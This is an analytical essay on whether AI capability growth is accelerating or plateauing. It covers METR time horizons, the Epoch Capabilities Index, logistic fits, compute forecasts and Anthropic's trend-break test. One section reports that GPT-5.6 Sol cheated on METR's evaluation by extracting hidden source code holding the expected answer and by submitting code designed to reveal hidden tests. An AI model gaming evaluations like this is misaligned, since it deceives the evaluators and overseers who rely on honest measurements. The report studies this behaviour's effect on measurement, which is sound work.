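Most of METR's alternatives lower the newest horizons more than the older ones, so the standard method may exaggerate recent acceleration. The gap between 12 and 5.3 hours is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months of growth if horizons double every four months. But all the values in the table lie within METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours.

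Choosing a different success rate can also change the trend. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes for 50% success, compared with 173 minutes for the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At 80% success, the estimates were 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 32 for the older model. The same release would therefore look like a leap in the 50% series and a pause in the 80% series.

### Three horizons for one model

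Cheating creates even larger differences. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
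|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

A doubling every four months would take Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to roughly 25 hours by late June. The standard rule therefore suggests no growth since February, while the other two suggest a dramatic acceleration. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

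If newer models cheat more often, how cheating is scored can also change the shape of the trend. Counting it as failure would lower the newest horizons the most and could create a false stall, while counting it as success could create a false acceleration.

METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. That is reasonable when assessing a model's risks, but an analyst who uses the trend to choose the most plausible horizon can't then treat that horizon as evidence about the trend.

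### What can a trend test do with such points?

METR set 16 hours as the limit for reliable measurements. Dropping every estimate above that limit would remove the strongest recent models and keep the weaker ones, which would bias the trend by making steady growth appear to level off.

A better approach is to treat a high value as "at least 16 hours". Statisticians call this a censored observation. In the fit, an ordinary point contributes the probability density of its measured value, while a censored point contributes the probability that the horizon is 16 hours or more:

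P(horizon ≥ 16 hours) = Φ((a + bt − log₂ 16) / σ),

where a + bt is the trend's prediction in base-2 logarithms of hours, σ is the typical distance of a model from the trend, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose σ is half a doubling. For a model released on a given date, the predicted horizon is 12 hours if the trend has stalled, 24 if it is steady and 48 if it is accelerating. The chance of a horizon of at least 16 hours is then 20%, 88% and 99.9%, respectively. Such a result is more than four times as likely under steady growth as under a stall, but only 1.1 times as likely under acceleration as under steady growth. Censored points can therefore provide evidence against a stall, but they provide little evidence about whether growth has sped up.

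This only works if 16 hours is a credible lower limit. For GPT-5.6 Sol it isn't, because the standard rule gives 11.3 hours. In such cases, the analyst can run the break test under each scoring rule and report a break only if it appears under all of them. Repeating the test many times, with each horizon drawn at random from its interval, also helps. In a note for METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors warned that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

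### Does capability have a natural scale?

Even with perfect tests, we would have to compare the sizes of improvements to say that capability is growing faster, and critics of the ECI and the time horizon argue that there is no natural unit for doing so. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better, just as a four-star rating ranks a hotel above a two-star one without meaning that it is twice as good.

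In the ECI, the S-shaped curve determines how many units a gain in benchmark score counts for. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, as does going from 73% to 88% or from 88% to 95%. Treating these gains as equal is a convenient convention, but they need not be equal in any other sense, and a different curve would size them differently.

Time horizons are measured in a real unit, hours, but an hour isn't obviously a unit of capability. The horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 for Opus 4.6. If every extra hour counted equally, this one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On a log scale, it is only a little more than one doubling. The log scale avoids the absurd conclusion but assumes that every doubling is an equal step.

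Fithian found that the step from 3 to 30 minutes is unusually easy for AI, which contradicts this assumption. An analyst can use the task results to correct the distortion, but the corrected scale still measures difficulty only on these tasks.

### Could two indices share the same artifact?

The 2024 speed-up seems more credible because both the ECI and the time horizon show it, but the critics point out that the tests changed at about the same time as the models. Developers introduced reasoning models, and researchers introduced many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, partly because the older ones no longer distinguished between the best models. If the ECI began to give more weight to the skills that were improving fastest, it would speed up even if average progress across all skills didn't.

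The new benchmarks also tend to have steeper curves, so a small gain in capability produces a larger gain in score. The critics estimate that the average slope α is about 1.5 times as high for benchmarks released since 2024 as for earlier ones, or about twice as high without the penalty that Ho and colleagues put on large parameter values.

If the ECI ignored these differences, slopes 1.5 times as steep would make steady progress appear to speed up 1.5-fold, and slopes twice as steep would be enough to explain Epoch AI's estimate of 1.85. The ECI does estimate each benchmark's slope, which should remove most of the effect, but only if all benchmarks follow the same S-shape. The penalty on large values could also lower the estimates of steep slopes, so that the fit needs larger differences in capability to explain the scores. But the penalty shrinks the capability estimates too, so its net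 effect isn't clear.

METR's suite may have a similar break between short and long tasks. It includes 66 very short tasks, such as single steps in software work, while nearly all the rest require many steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. Raising p from 90% to 95% raises the success rate on a ten-step task from 35% to 60%. As models master the short tasks and begin to differ mainly on the longer ones, steady improvement per step could look like an acceleration. Opus 4.6's horizon fell when its short-task failures were removed, which fits this idea because it suggests that short and long tasks don't follow a single curve.

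This explanation is possible but unproven. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and its slope is unusually low, as the critics would expect. But the other explanations discussed earlier also fit.

However, the changing mix of tests may reflect a real change in which abilities matter. If difficult work generally depends more on reasoning than easy work does, harder tests should give reasoning more weight, and correcting the index for this would hide progress.

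### How could we test this?

Commenters on the critics' argument have proposed several checks. One is to refit the ECI with other link functions, the curves that connect capability with scores, and see whether the speed-up remains. Another is to score each model only on benchmarks that are older than the model, so that nobody could have designed them around it. A third is to let a benchmark's slope differ between models released before and after the benchmark.

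The best models often score near the ceiling on older benchmarks, so if only those are used, the speed-up might disappear simply because the tests can't measure it. Even a leading proponent of the critique expects the speed-up to persist under a different link function and to shrink only slightly with older benchmarks. If it disappeared, that would be strong evidence of an artifact, but if it persisted, the measure would still lack a natural scale.

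More frequent releases probably don't explain the speed-up, because Epoch AI's daily series also support one. However, any bias in the benchmarks also affects the daily values.

Ho and colleagues had already run several checks, which they report in Appendix E. In their main analysis, capability grew by 0.55 units a year.

| Change to the analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Drop benchmarks at random, 100 times | Median of 0.54 units a year, range 0.43 to 0.64 (95%) |
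| Use another benchmark to set the zero and the unit | Very small changes in capability |
| Replace the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% | Almost the same fit (R² of 0.868 instead of 0.864) |
| Compare benchmarks that developers report with those they don't | Capability 0.12 units higher on those they report, not statistically significant |
| Include data from before 2023 | 0.42 units a year, with a 1.7-fold speed-up in mid-2024 |

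These results make it unlikely that the overall rise depends on one benchmark or on the exact shape of the curve. The cut-off line treats steps near the ceiling very differently from the S-curve, yet it fits just as well, probably because most models also have mid-range scores on other benchmarks.

The checks are less informative about the speed-up, partly because only the last row gives a new estimate of it. Dropping benchmarks at random also does little to correct an unbalanced collection, because a random sample from a set dominated by mathematics and reasoning will usually be dominated by them too. A stronger test would remove all the mathematics benchmarks, or all those from after 2023, and search for the break again.

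The comparison of reported and unreported benchmarks checks whether developers tune their models to the tests they advertise. The difference is 0.12 units, which is less than three months of progress. But with only 9 reported benchmarks and 10 unreported ones, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect.

### The tilt toward mathematics and programming

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning. This affects the scores because different companies' models have different strengths. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which includes images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Adding several programming benchmarks would therefore raise Claude's score, and if Claude were in the lead, the frontier would rise too.

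Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both can affect the result, because the benchmark then counts twice even though no model has answered a new question.

METR's tasks also lean toward technical work that a computer can check. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks and their success rates fall substantially when people judge the work as a whole. In the November update, models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Naam argues that benchmarks in general favor clear-cut tasks because those are easier to score.

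### Which findings survive a change of scale?

If we stretch some parts of a capability scale and compress others, the models stay in the same order, so any finding that depends only on that order still holds. For example, GPT-4 still leads for 352 days if its successor's narrow lead is real, and o1 still ranks above GPT-4.5, which came out two months later.

Sharp changes in slope are partly protected too. If g is a smooth, increasing function that converts the old scale C into a new one, the new slope is

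dg(C)/dt = g′(C) · dC/dt.

A smooth rescaling g of capability C can't create or remove a sharp corner in the trend. Capability is the same just before and just after the corner, so the rescaling multiplies both slopes by the same factor, g′(C), and their ratio doesn't change. A scale with a corner of its own, which might occur where two sets of tests are joined, can create or remove a corner in the trend.

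This protection applies only at the corner. Estimates usually compare average slopes over a year or more, and g′(C) can change as capability changes over that time. The measure can therefore turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line, or do the opposite.

| Finding | After a smooth change of scale |
|---|---|
| Order of the models and length of each lead | Unchanged |
| Slope ratio exactly at a sharp corner | Unchanged |
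| Average speed-up of 1.85 times on the ECI | Size can change |
| Gradual acceleration | Can disappear or reverse |
| Straight ECI trend since September 2024 | Can bend up or down |
| Stall defined as a gain of less than 4 points a year | Can disappear |
| Stall defined as a year without a new record | Unchanged |

The ECI data don't show whether the change in 2024 was abrupt, since a smooth quadratic curve fits nearly as well. The claims that progress roughly doubled in speed and has been steady since therefore both depend on the scale. An analyst who rejects the first claim because capability has no natural unit can't use the second as evidence against further acceleration.

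Trends in compute and cost don't have this problem, because operations and dollars are real units. A claim about METR's tasks doesn't need a general scale of capability either. If the length of software tasks that models complete half the time has started doubling every three months instead of every six, that is a real change, provided that the measured lengths are right and the mix of tasks hasn't caused it.

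## Can the data tell lasting growth from the approach to a plateau?

No real quantity grows exponentially forever, so the useful question is how far away the limit is. Growth toward a limit usually follows an S-curve, and the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. Analysts can therefore fit both curves to the same time-horizon data and get very different forecasts for the next few years.

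### Why early growth hides the ceiling

The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, obtains it by subtracting a small term from the equation for exponential growth:

dy/dt = ry − ry²/K = ry(1 − y/K).

On a log scale, the slope of a logistic curve at any moment is r(1 − y/K), where y is the measured quantity (for example, the time horizon), r is its early growth rate and K is its ceiling. At 5% of the ceiling, y is still growing at 95% of its early rate. If y doubled every 4 months at first, it would go from 5% to half of the ceiling in only 17 months.

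| Share of the ceiling | Months after reaching 5% | Doubling time at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 4.2 months |
| 10% | 4 | 4.4 months |
| 25% | 11 | 5.3 months |
| 50% | 17 | 8 months |
| 75% | 23 | 16 months |
| 90% | 30 | 40 months |

At 25% of its ceiling, the curve is 25% below an exponential with the same early growth, a gap of 0.4 doublings. If individual models typically lie half a doubling from the trend, nobody would notice that gap. Even at half the ceiling, the gap is only one doubling.

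Early data therefore put almost no upper limit on the ceiling K. If the horizon has reached 12 hours, it would now double every 4.2 months with a ceiling of 240 hours and every 4.02 months with a ceiling of 2,400 hours, a difference too small to measure. But the growth rate would fall to half its early value after 17 months under the lower ceiling and after about 30 months under the higher one.

Each tenfold increase in the ceiling K delays the slowdown by only 13 months, so even a very high ceiling doesn't postpone it for long. But the horizon grows tenfold in those 13 months. Ord notes that a growth model can stay accurate over a huge range of capability even if it eventually fails.

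### S-curves fitted to METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They estimated that the curve passed its inflection point on June 6, 2025. The horizon grows fastest, in hours per month, at the inflection point, which on a logistic curve comes at half the ceiling.

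They also fitted a model with two technologies, the base language model and reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

The base and reasoning terms each follow a separate logistic curve over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The estimated inflection points were November 21, 2024, for base capabilities and June 6, 2026, for reasoning. Ge and colleagues concluded that progress would soon level off unless there was another breakthrough. They described this as a plausible alternative to METR's forecast and did not claim to refute it.

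The paper compares the curves by their squared errors on the raw horizons. It doesn't state the unit, but the numbers only make sense in minutes. Taking square roots gives the typical error of each curve.

| Curve | What the fit tried to match | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One logistic curve | Horizons in minutes | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | Success or failure on each task | 14 minutes |
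| METR's exponential | Logarithms of the horizons | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, flexible curves | Success or failure on each task | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | Success or failure on each task | 54 minutes |

The single logistic curve has by far the lowest error, but it is also the only one that the researchers fitted to minimise that error. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that their two-technology model has more parameters than METR's line. It uses six to describe the trend across 15 AI models.

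Measuring errors in minutes also makes the longest horizons dominate the fit. Missing a horizon of 173 minutes by 10% produces a squared error 12 times as large as predicting 10 minutes for a model with a horizon of 5 minutes. On a log scale, the second squared error is more than 50 times as large as the first.

This makes the fit very poor for the early years. The paper doesn't report the fitted ceiling, but a logistic curve with its midpoint in June 2025 and a ceiling of about three and a half hours passes close to METR's estimates from 2024 and 2025 and has about the same typical error as the paper's fit. At GPT-4's release in March 2023, that curve gives a horizon of well under a minute, while METR measured about five minutes. The curve is too low by more than a factor of ten there, but this adds little to the total error because the error is measured in minutes, so the fit in effect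 describes only the models since 2024.

On a log scale, the slope of a logistic curve can only fall. METR's horizons grew faster after 2024 than before, so a logistic curve fitted to their logarithms would probably have a ceiling too distant to estimate. This may explain why METR, according to Ge and colleagues, found an inflection point far in the future.

In the version of its paper that gives the 207-day doubling time, METR makes the weaker claim that the start of any logistic curve looks very similar to an exponential and that, without signs of levelling off, it is essentially impossible to predict when or whether the horizon will plateau. METR chose the exponential because it fitted well with only two parameters, and thought twelve models were too few for more complicated curves. That is a good reason to describe past growth with a simple curve, but it isn't evidence that a plateau is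 far off.

The ceiling of three and a half hours also depends on the logistic curve's symmetry, which makes the second half of the growth mirror the first. The Gompertz curve, another common S-curve, reaches its inflection point at 37% of its ceiling. With the same horizon at the inflection point, it would level off at almost five hours. Data from before the midpoint can't show which shape the second half will take.

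### How the forecasts have done

Later measurements quickly passed that ceiling. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in the fit. METR first estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4.8 hours on the old task suite. It then put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February 2026 and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

The estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from METR's new task suite, which raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts it at about five and a half hours. This is less than half of Opus 4.6's estimate but just inside its interval of 5 to 66 hours, so Opus 4.6's result alone doesn't rule out the ceiling. Together, the results for the three models make a plateau at that level very unlikely.

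METR's original exponential was also too low. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max onward, it would have reached only about four hours by February 2026, or six after adjusting for the new suite. The two-technology model gives nearly the same projections as METR's exponential until July 2026, so it underestimated the early 2026 models too.

Its predicted plateau is harder to check because it begins after that date, when the best models had already reached the limit of METR's tasks. The ECI kept rising in a straight line to November 2026, but such a recent slowdown would barely show. If growth had fallen from 14 to 7 points a year in June, the index would have been about 3 points lower by November than without the slowdown, which is less than the uncertainty in comparing two leading models.

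### Earlier claims of a plateau

In late 2024, several people in the industry suggested that making language models larger no longer brought worthwhile gains. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a prominent supporter of scaling, told Reuters that "now we're back in the age of wonder and discovery once again". The essay *Is AI progress slowing down?*, which quotes him, reported that many now considered model scaling dead and expected further gains from letting models compute for longer before answering. The essay said it was too early to declare model scaling dead.

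The claim was partly right about the method. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 after roughly ten times as much initial training as earlier models, fell almost exactly on the slower ECI trend from before reasoning models. But AI progress as a whole did not slow. The reasoning model o1 was already well above that trend, and the frontier kept rising faster than it had before 2024.

Talk of a plateau returned after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, much of it from people disappointed that the model felt like a smaller advance than GPT-4 had. GPT-5 scored 3.2 points above o3 on the ECI, less than four months after o3's release. The expected gain at the trend rate was about 4.3 points, and the shortfall of about one point was well within the measurement error. The ECI trend stayed straight for at least another year, and METR's time horizon estimates rose to several times GPT-5's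 within six months.

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an undated post, addressed whether progress had slowed by citing METR's shorter doubling time since 2024. It predicted that if that rate continued, by the end of 2027 AI would complete software tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours). A time horizon that started at Opus 4.6's 12 hours and doubled every four months would reach 167 hours around May 2027.

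Two failed claims of a plateau are weak evidence that the next one will fail, because a plateau could still come after many wrong predictions. Both claims relied on remarks by insiders or impressions of a single release, neither of which can show the slope of a trend. In 2024, people correctly noticed that one source of progress was weakening but underestimated another that was just starting.

### Stacked S-curves

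Long exponential growth can consist of many S-curves in succession, with a new method taking off as an old one matures. Ge and colleagues analysed a simplified version in which total capability is the product of k logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα),

where x is time and α is the spacing. The slope of log f is

[1 − σ(x − α)] + [1 − σ(x − 2α)] + … + [1 − σ(x − kα)].

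Each bracket is close to 1 before that technology's midpoint and close to 0 afterward. The slope therefore roughly equals the number of technologies that haven't reached their midpoints. With three technologies, it falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. Growth looks exponential at first, slows after each midpoint and stops after the last one.

This version can't produce a speed-up, and so can't explain the change in 2024, because all the technologies improve from the beginning and can only drop out. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data is more realistic in this respect, because reasoning adds nothing until the first reasoning model appears. If reasoning then improves quickly, the horizon grows faster than it did with base models alone.

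Multiplying the technologies is an assumption. Reasoning seems to need a strong base model, which supports the assumption, but the researchers say it still needs substantial testing.

If each method yields limited gains, growth lasts only as long as new methods arrive quickly enough to replace the old ones. Forecasting exponential growth therefore means implicitly predicting that these discoveries will continue. The record since 2012 makes that prediction reasonable, but fitting a curve can't show when the next discovery will come.

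Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, fitted a sum of logistic curves to the cumulative number of notable AI systems since 1950. They estimated that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024 and would fade around 2035 to 2040 without a fundamental innovation. Counts of AI research papers gave similar dates. But these data measure activity rather than capability, so if a few companies built fewer and much better systems, the count would level off while capability accelerated.

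Some evidence suggests that new ideas are becoming harder to sustain. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They counted a noun as an idea if it appeared in at least ten abstracts in two consecutive years, and tracked how many were in active use. After AlexNet in 2012 and the Transformer in 2017, the number rose along a logistic curve toward a higher ceiling, then fell below it. The fall was modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer.

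Lu and colleagues suggest that a successful breakthrough attracts so many researchers that fewer alternatives remain to build its successor from. Of the researchers who changed subfield, 54% moved into AI. The number of ideas seems to have started falling again since large language models arrived, but Lu and colleagues consider the period since 2022 too short for a firm conclusion. Nouns in abstracts are also a loose measure of useful methods, and leading developers no longer publish much of what they discover. Reasoning models appeared in 2024 despite this concentration of research.

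### What slower compute growth would do

Forecasters can also predict a slowdown by looking at what drives progress instead of extending the trend. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, derives the result mentioned earlier, that halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

The derivation starts by assuming that the horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A. If ε is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more effective compute, then

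growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A).

The next assumption is that better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute E, and that ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ.

Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom grow equally fast, so in the long run

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

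If developers also keep the ratio of experiments to training constant, both kinds of compute grow at the same rate as their total, and

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total research compute.

Whitfill and colleagues then observe that the horizon and compute each grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. Under the model, ε must therefore have been constant too. If it stays constant, growth in the horizon will remain proportional to growth in compute.

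They tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, so the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. A fit with the same slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model divided its compute between size and training data. The trend flattened slightly at the top. Most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the researchers don't consider two families decisive.

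The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its computing budget, as reported in September 2025, in which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterward. With this slowdown, the model's predicted date for a one-month horizon at 50% success moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

Later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after the slowdown. Suppose the doubling time rises from 7 to 14 months in 2028. A milestone two doublings beyond that point arrives 14 months late, and one six doublings beyond it arrives 42 months late. If extra compute also brings diminishing returns, as the flattening in the test suggests, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two.

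The model's most questionable assumption is that better algorithms depend only on compute. Adding researchers to the equation changes the result little, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI systems that do the research could change the result much more, but the model by design excludes AI improving its own algorithms without more compute.

The premise of constant growth also looks weaker now. Training compute has grown at a fairly steady rate since 2020, while the horizon's doubling time has roughly halved, so the horizon's growth rate has roughly doubled relative to that of compute. New training methods could explain this, but it means the ratio between the two growth rates isn't fixed.

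Faster growth also reduces the projected delays, because more milestones arrive before compute slows. At the recent pace, the horizon at 50% success would reach one month in 2027. The horizon at 80% success has been four to six times shorter, a gap that takes eight to ten months of growth to close, so it would reach one month in early 2028. The projected delays assume slower horizon growth than METR has since measured, though the conclusion that compute matters may still be right.

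### Longer construction times

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argued that the growth of compute will slow because large projects take longer to build. Investors are unlikely to spend a thousand times more at once. They will probably expand in steps, waiting to see whether each new model earns money before deciding on the next step, and they must wait longer when each project takes longer.

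| What a developer needs | Investment | Time to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About $30 billion | 2 years |
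| A new advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

From these figures, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it, although the article's conclusion implies eight months. OpenAI had computing equipment worth over $15 billion, and that value was growing 2.2× a year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Longer construction times would delay that to about 2035.

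An extra year per tenfold increase would by itself delay the trillion-dollar mark only to about 2032. The article reaches 2035 by assuming that delays accumulate as projects grow, but it doesn't show the calculation. Its argument for a delay is therefore more convincing than the 2035 date.

Builders can also move faster than the table suggests. xAI completed its first Colossus data center in 122 days, and developers can seek permits before they have all the money. The more recent figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending show no slowdown yet. Even if total compute grows more slowly, Epoch AI thought training runs could continue to grow 5× a year for another one or two years by taking a larger share of it. The slowdown would then affect capabilities later than construction.

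### Ord's case for slower progress from 2027

Ord expects the benefits of scaling to weaken even if developers keep buying chips. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that halving a language model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. In the published scaling laws, error falls roughly as compute to the power −0.05, so halving it takes 2^(1/0.05), or 2²⁰ (about a million), times the compute. Developers have managed one such increase, but another would be extremely expensive.

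In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he applied this reasoning to all the ways in which developers currently use more compute:

- **Initial training on text.** High-quality text is running out, and Ord thinks that the practical gains are too.
- **Reinforcement learning.** In February 2026, he estimated that developers could expand it about tenfold before it used as much compute as initial training, and perhaps tenfold again after that.
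- **Longer reasoning.** Letting a model compute for longer raises the cost of every use, which limits how many people can afford it.

Ord estimated that scaling would contribute about half as much to AI progress as it had since 2020. He expected perhaps a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He acknowledged that new methods might keep arriving, in which case the long-term trend could continue as a stack of S-curves.

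His 2027 date partly reflects how quickly the remaining room for growth could run out. If compute for reinforcement learning grew tenfold a year, a hundredfold increase would take only two years. But he doesn't give a growth rate, and the date is a judgment, not the output of a model.

OpenAI argues that better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute, and reports that both roughly tripled each year. Ord replied in the thread that revenue growth may be letting OpenAI buy more compute, so the similar growth rates don't show that more compute will produce proportionally more revenue. This matters because scaling with poor technical returns can still continue for years if customers pay enough for small improvements.

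*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that developers have twice found a new way to scale and may do so again. Even if they don't, it argues, algorithms improve about 3× a year and hardware 1.4×, so effective compute would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years if investment stayed a constant share of the economy.

The two sides are closer than they seem, because the reply uses "immense growth" for what Ord would call a slowdown, a growth rate roughly half the present one on a log scale. Training compute is growing 5× a year and algorithms are improving 3× a year, so effective compute is growing about 15× a year. A fall to 4.2× a year would reduce the slope on a log scale to 53% of its current value.

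The main disagreement is over whether algorithms would keep improving at 3× a year with so little new compute for experiments. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, their progress would slow. If compute grew only 1.4× a year instead of 5×, the horizon would grow at about a fifth of its former rate, so a doubling time of 4 months would become 19 months. If algorithms kept improving at their present pace, it would become about 7 or 8 months.

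### What would separate the views?

Another year of steady growth wouldn't settle the argument. Ben West, a main author of METR's original paper, asked Ord in the discussion thread whether a trend that stayed straight through the end of 2026 would mean that AI had moved to a new S-curve. Ord answered that existing methods still had room to grow, and that METR's horizons might keep rising because developers spend more compute on each task. He therefore expected benchmarks that leave out cost to hide some of the slowdown.

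Steady growth can still rule out low ceilings. Rearranging the logistic equation gives

K = y / (1 − q),

where q is the current slope divided by the early slope. If the horizon reaches 100 hours and the slope is still at least 80% of its early value, the ceiling must be at least 500 hours. Someone who predicts a plateau should therefore state a ceiling, because a logistic curve with an unknown ceiling is compatible with almost any amount of growth.

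If growth does slow, the order of events would help to identify the cause.

| View | Expected pattern | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| One logistic curve with a stated ceiling | Growth slows as the horizon rises, even if compute keeps growing | The horizon passes the ceiling |
| Stacked S-curves | Growth slows as methods mature and recovers when a new one arrives | Steady growth for years with no important new method |
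| Growth proportional to compute | Growth slows shortly after research compute does, by the same proportion | Compute growth halves but horizon growth doesn't |
| Ord's forecast | Growth slows from 2027, especially at a fixed cost per task | Steady growth at a fixed cost through 2027 and 2028 |

Testing these predictions would require two data series that are mostly not public. One is the total compute each developer uses for research, which outsiders can only estimate from spending. The other is the time horizon at a fixed cost per task, so that models can't score higher just by using more compute. The tests should also include tasks whose answers are hard to check, because Ord expects weaker progress where reinforcement learning helps less.

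Even with better data, analysts could tell a plateau from lasting growth only after a delay. As calculated earlier, if the ECI's growth halved and new records also came half as often, the slowdown would take about a year to become clear. If it began at the start of 2027, analysts probably couldn't confirm it from the index before 2028.

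## Can a break show that AI is speeding up its own development?

If AI models help to build their successors, better models speed up research, which produces better models sooner. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on how the model was tested, quotes a threshold for this from the company's safety policy. Anthropic would reach the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

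For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. Since April 2026, it has used a trend-break test as part of the evidence. The test can detect a faster pace, but benchmark scores can't show what caused it.

### The slope ratio for Mythos Preview

Anthropic introduced the test in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on April 7, 2026, and made available only to selected partners. Anthropic fitted Epoch AI's S-shaped equation to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models came from Epoch AI's public data, but most of the benchmarks were internal. Few models and benchmarks connect the public and internal data, so scores on this Anthropic ECI (AECI) aren't comparable with public ECI scores.

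Anthropic kept only its own models that set a new record, each at its best setting. It then fitted two lines, trying the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a slope ratio of 1.86. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3.

To estimate the uncertainty of each score, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took the middle 95% of the results. These intervals are probably too narrow, because any two of the random sets share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average of independent benchmarks, this method gives an interval about half as wide as the true one. The same problem applies to the index, although it isn't a simple average. Even so, the interval for Mythos Preview was wide, because few of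 the benchmarks were hard enough to test it properly.

Anthropic also refitted the index as of each past release date to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out, but the card includes no figures from this check. Anthropic describes the slope ratio as relatively stable when it removed groups of benchmarks or models, but writes in the card's conclusion that the size of the bend varied significantly under such changes. It considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty.

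Outsiders can't repeat the calculation without the internal scores. Ramez Naam tried to convert Mythos Preview's score to the public scale and found a less impressive jump, but his chart's score for Claude 3 Opus doesn't match the public one.

### What one point can establish

A single high score at the end of a series is evidence that something unusual has happened. How strong the evidence is depends on how closely the earlier models follow their trend. In its card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line of 13.6 points a year to eight models up to Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. If the earlier models typically miss the line by 2 points, a departure at least that large in either direction has about a 6% chance of occurring by luck. If they typically miss it by 1 point, the chance is about 0.4%. (Both figures assume evenly spaced models with independent, normally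 distributed errors.)

One point can't show whether the slope has changed, because a one-off jump and a steeper line can both pass through it. A jump alone would produce ratios close to the range from 1.86 to 4.3. If all the earlier models lay exactly on the line of 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, a joined fit would give a ratio of 1.9 with the break at Opus 4.5 and 3.6 with the break at Opus 4.6.

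If the second line runs straight from the break to the newest model, a jump of J points gives

slope ratio = 1 + J / (b × T),

where b is the old slope and T is the time in years between the break and the newest model.

| Time since the break | Ratio from a one-off jump of 5.8 points |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.6 |
| 6 months | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 1.4 |
| 24 months | 1.2 |

A jump of this size produces a ratio above 2 whenever the break is less than about five months old. The word "sustained" in Anthropic's test therefore matters a lot, because a ratio from two months of data can't meet that condition, however high it is.

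### What later models showed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 point above the old trend line, which is within the margin of error.

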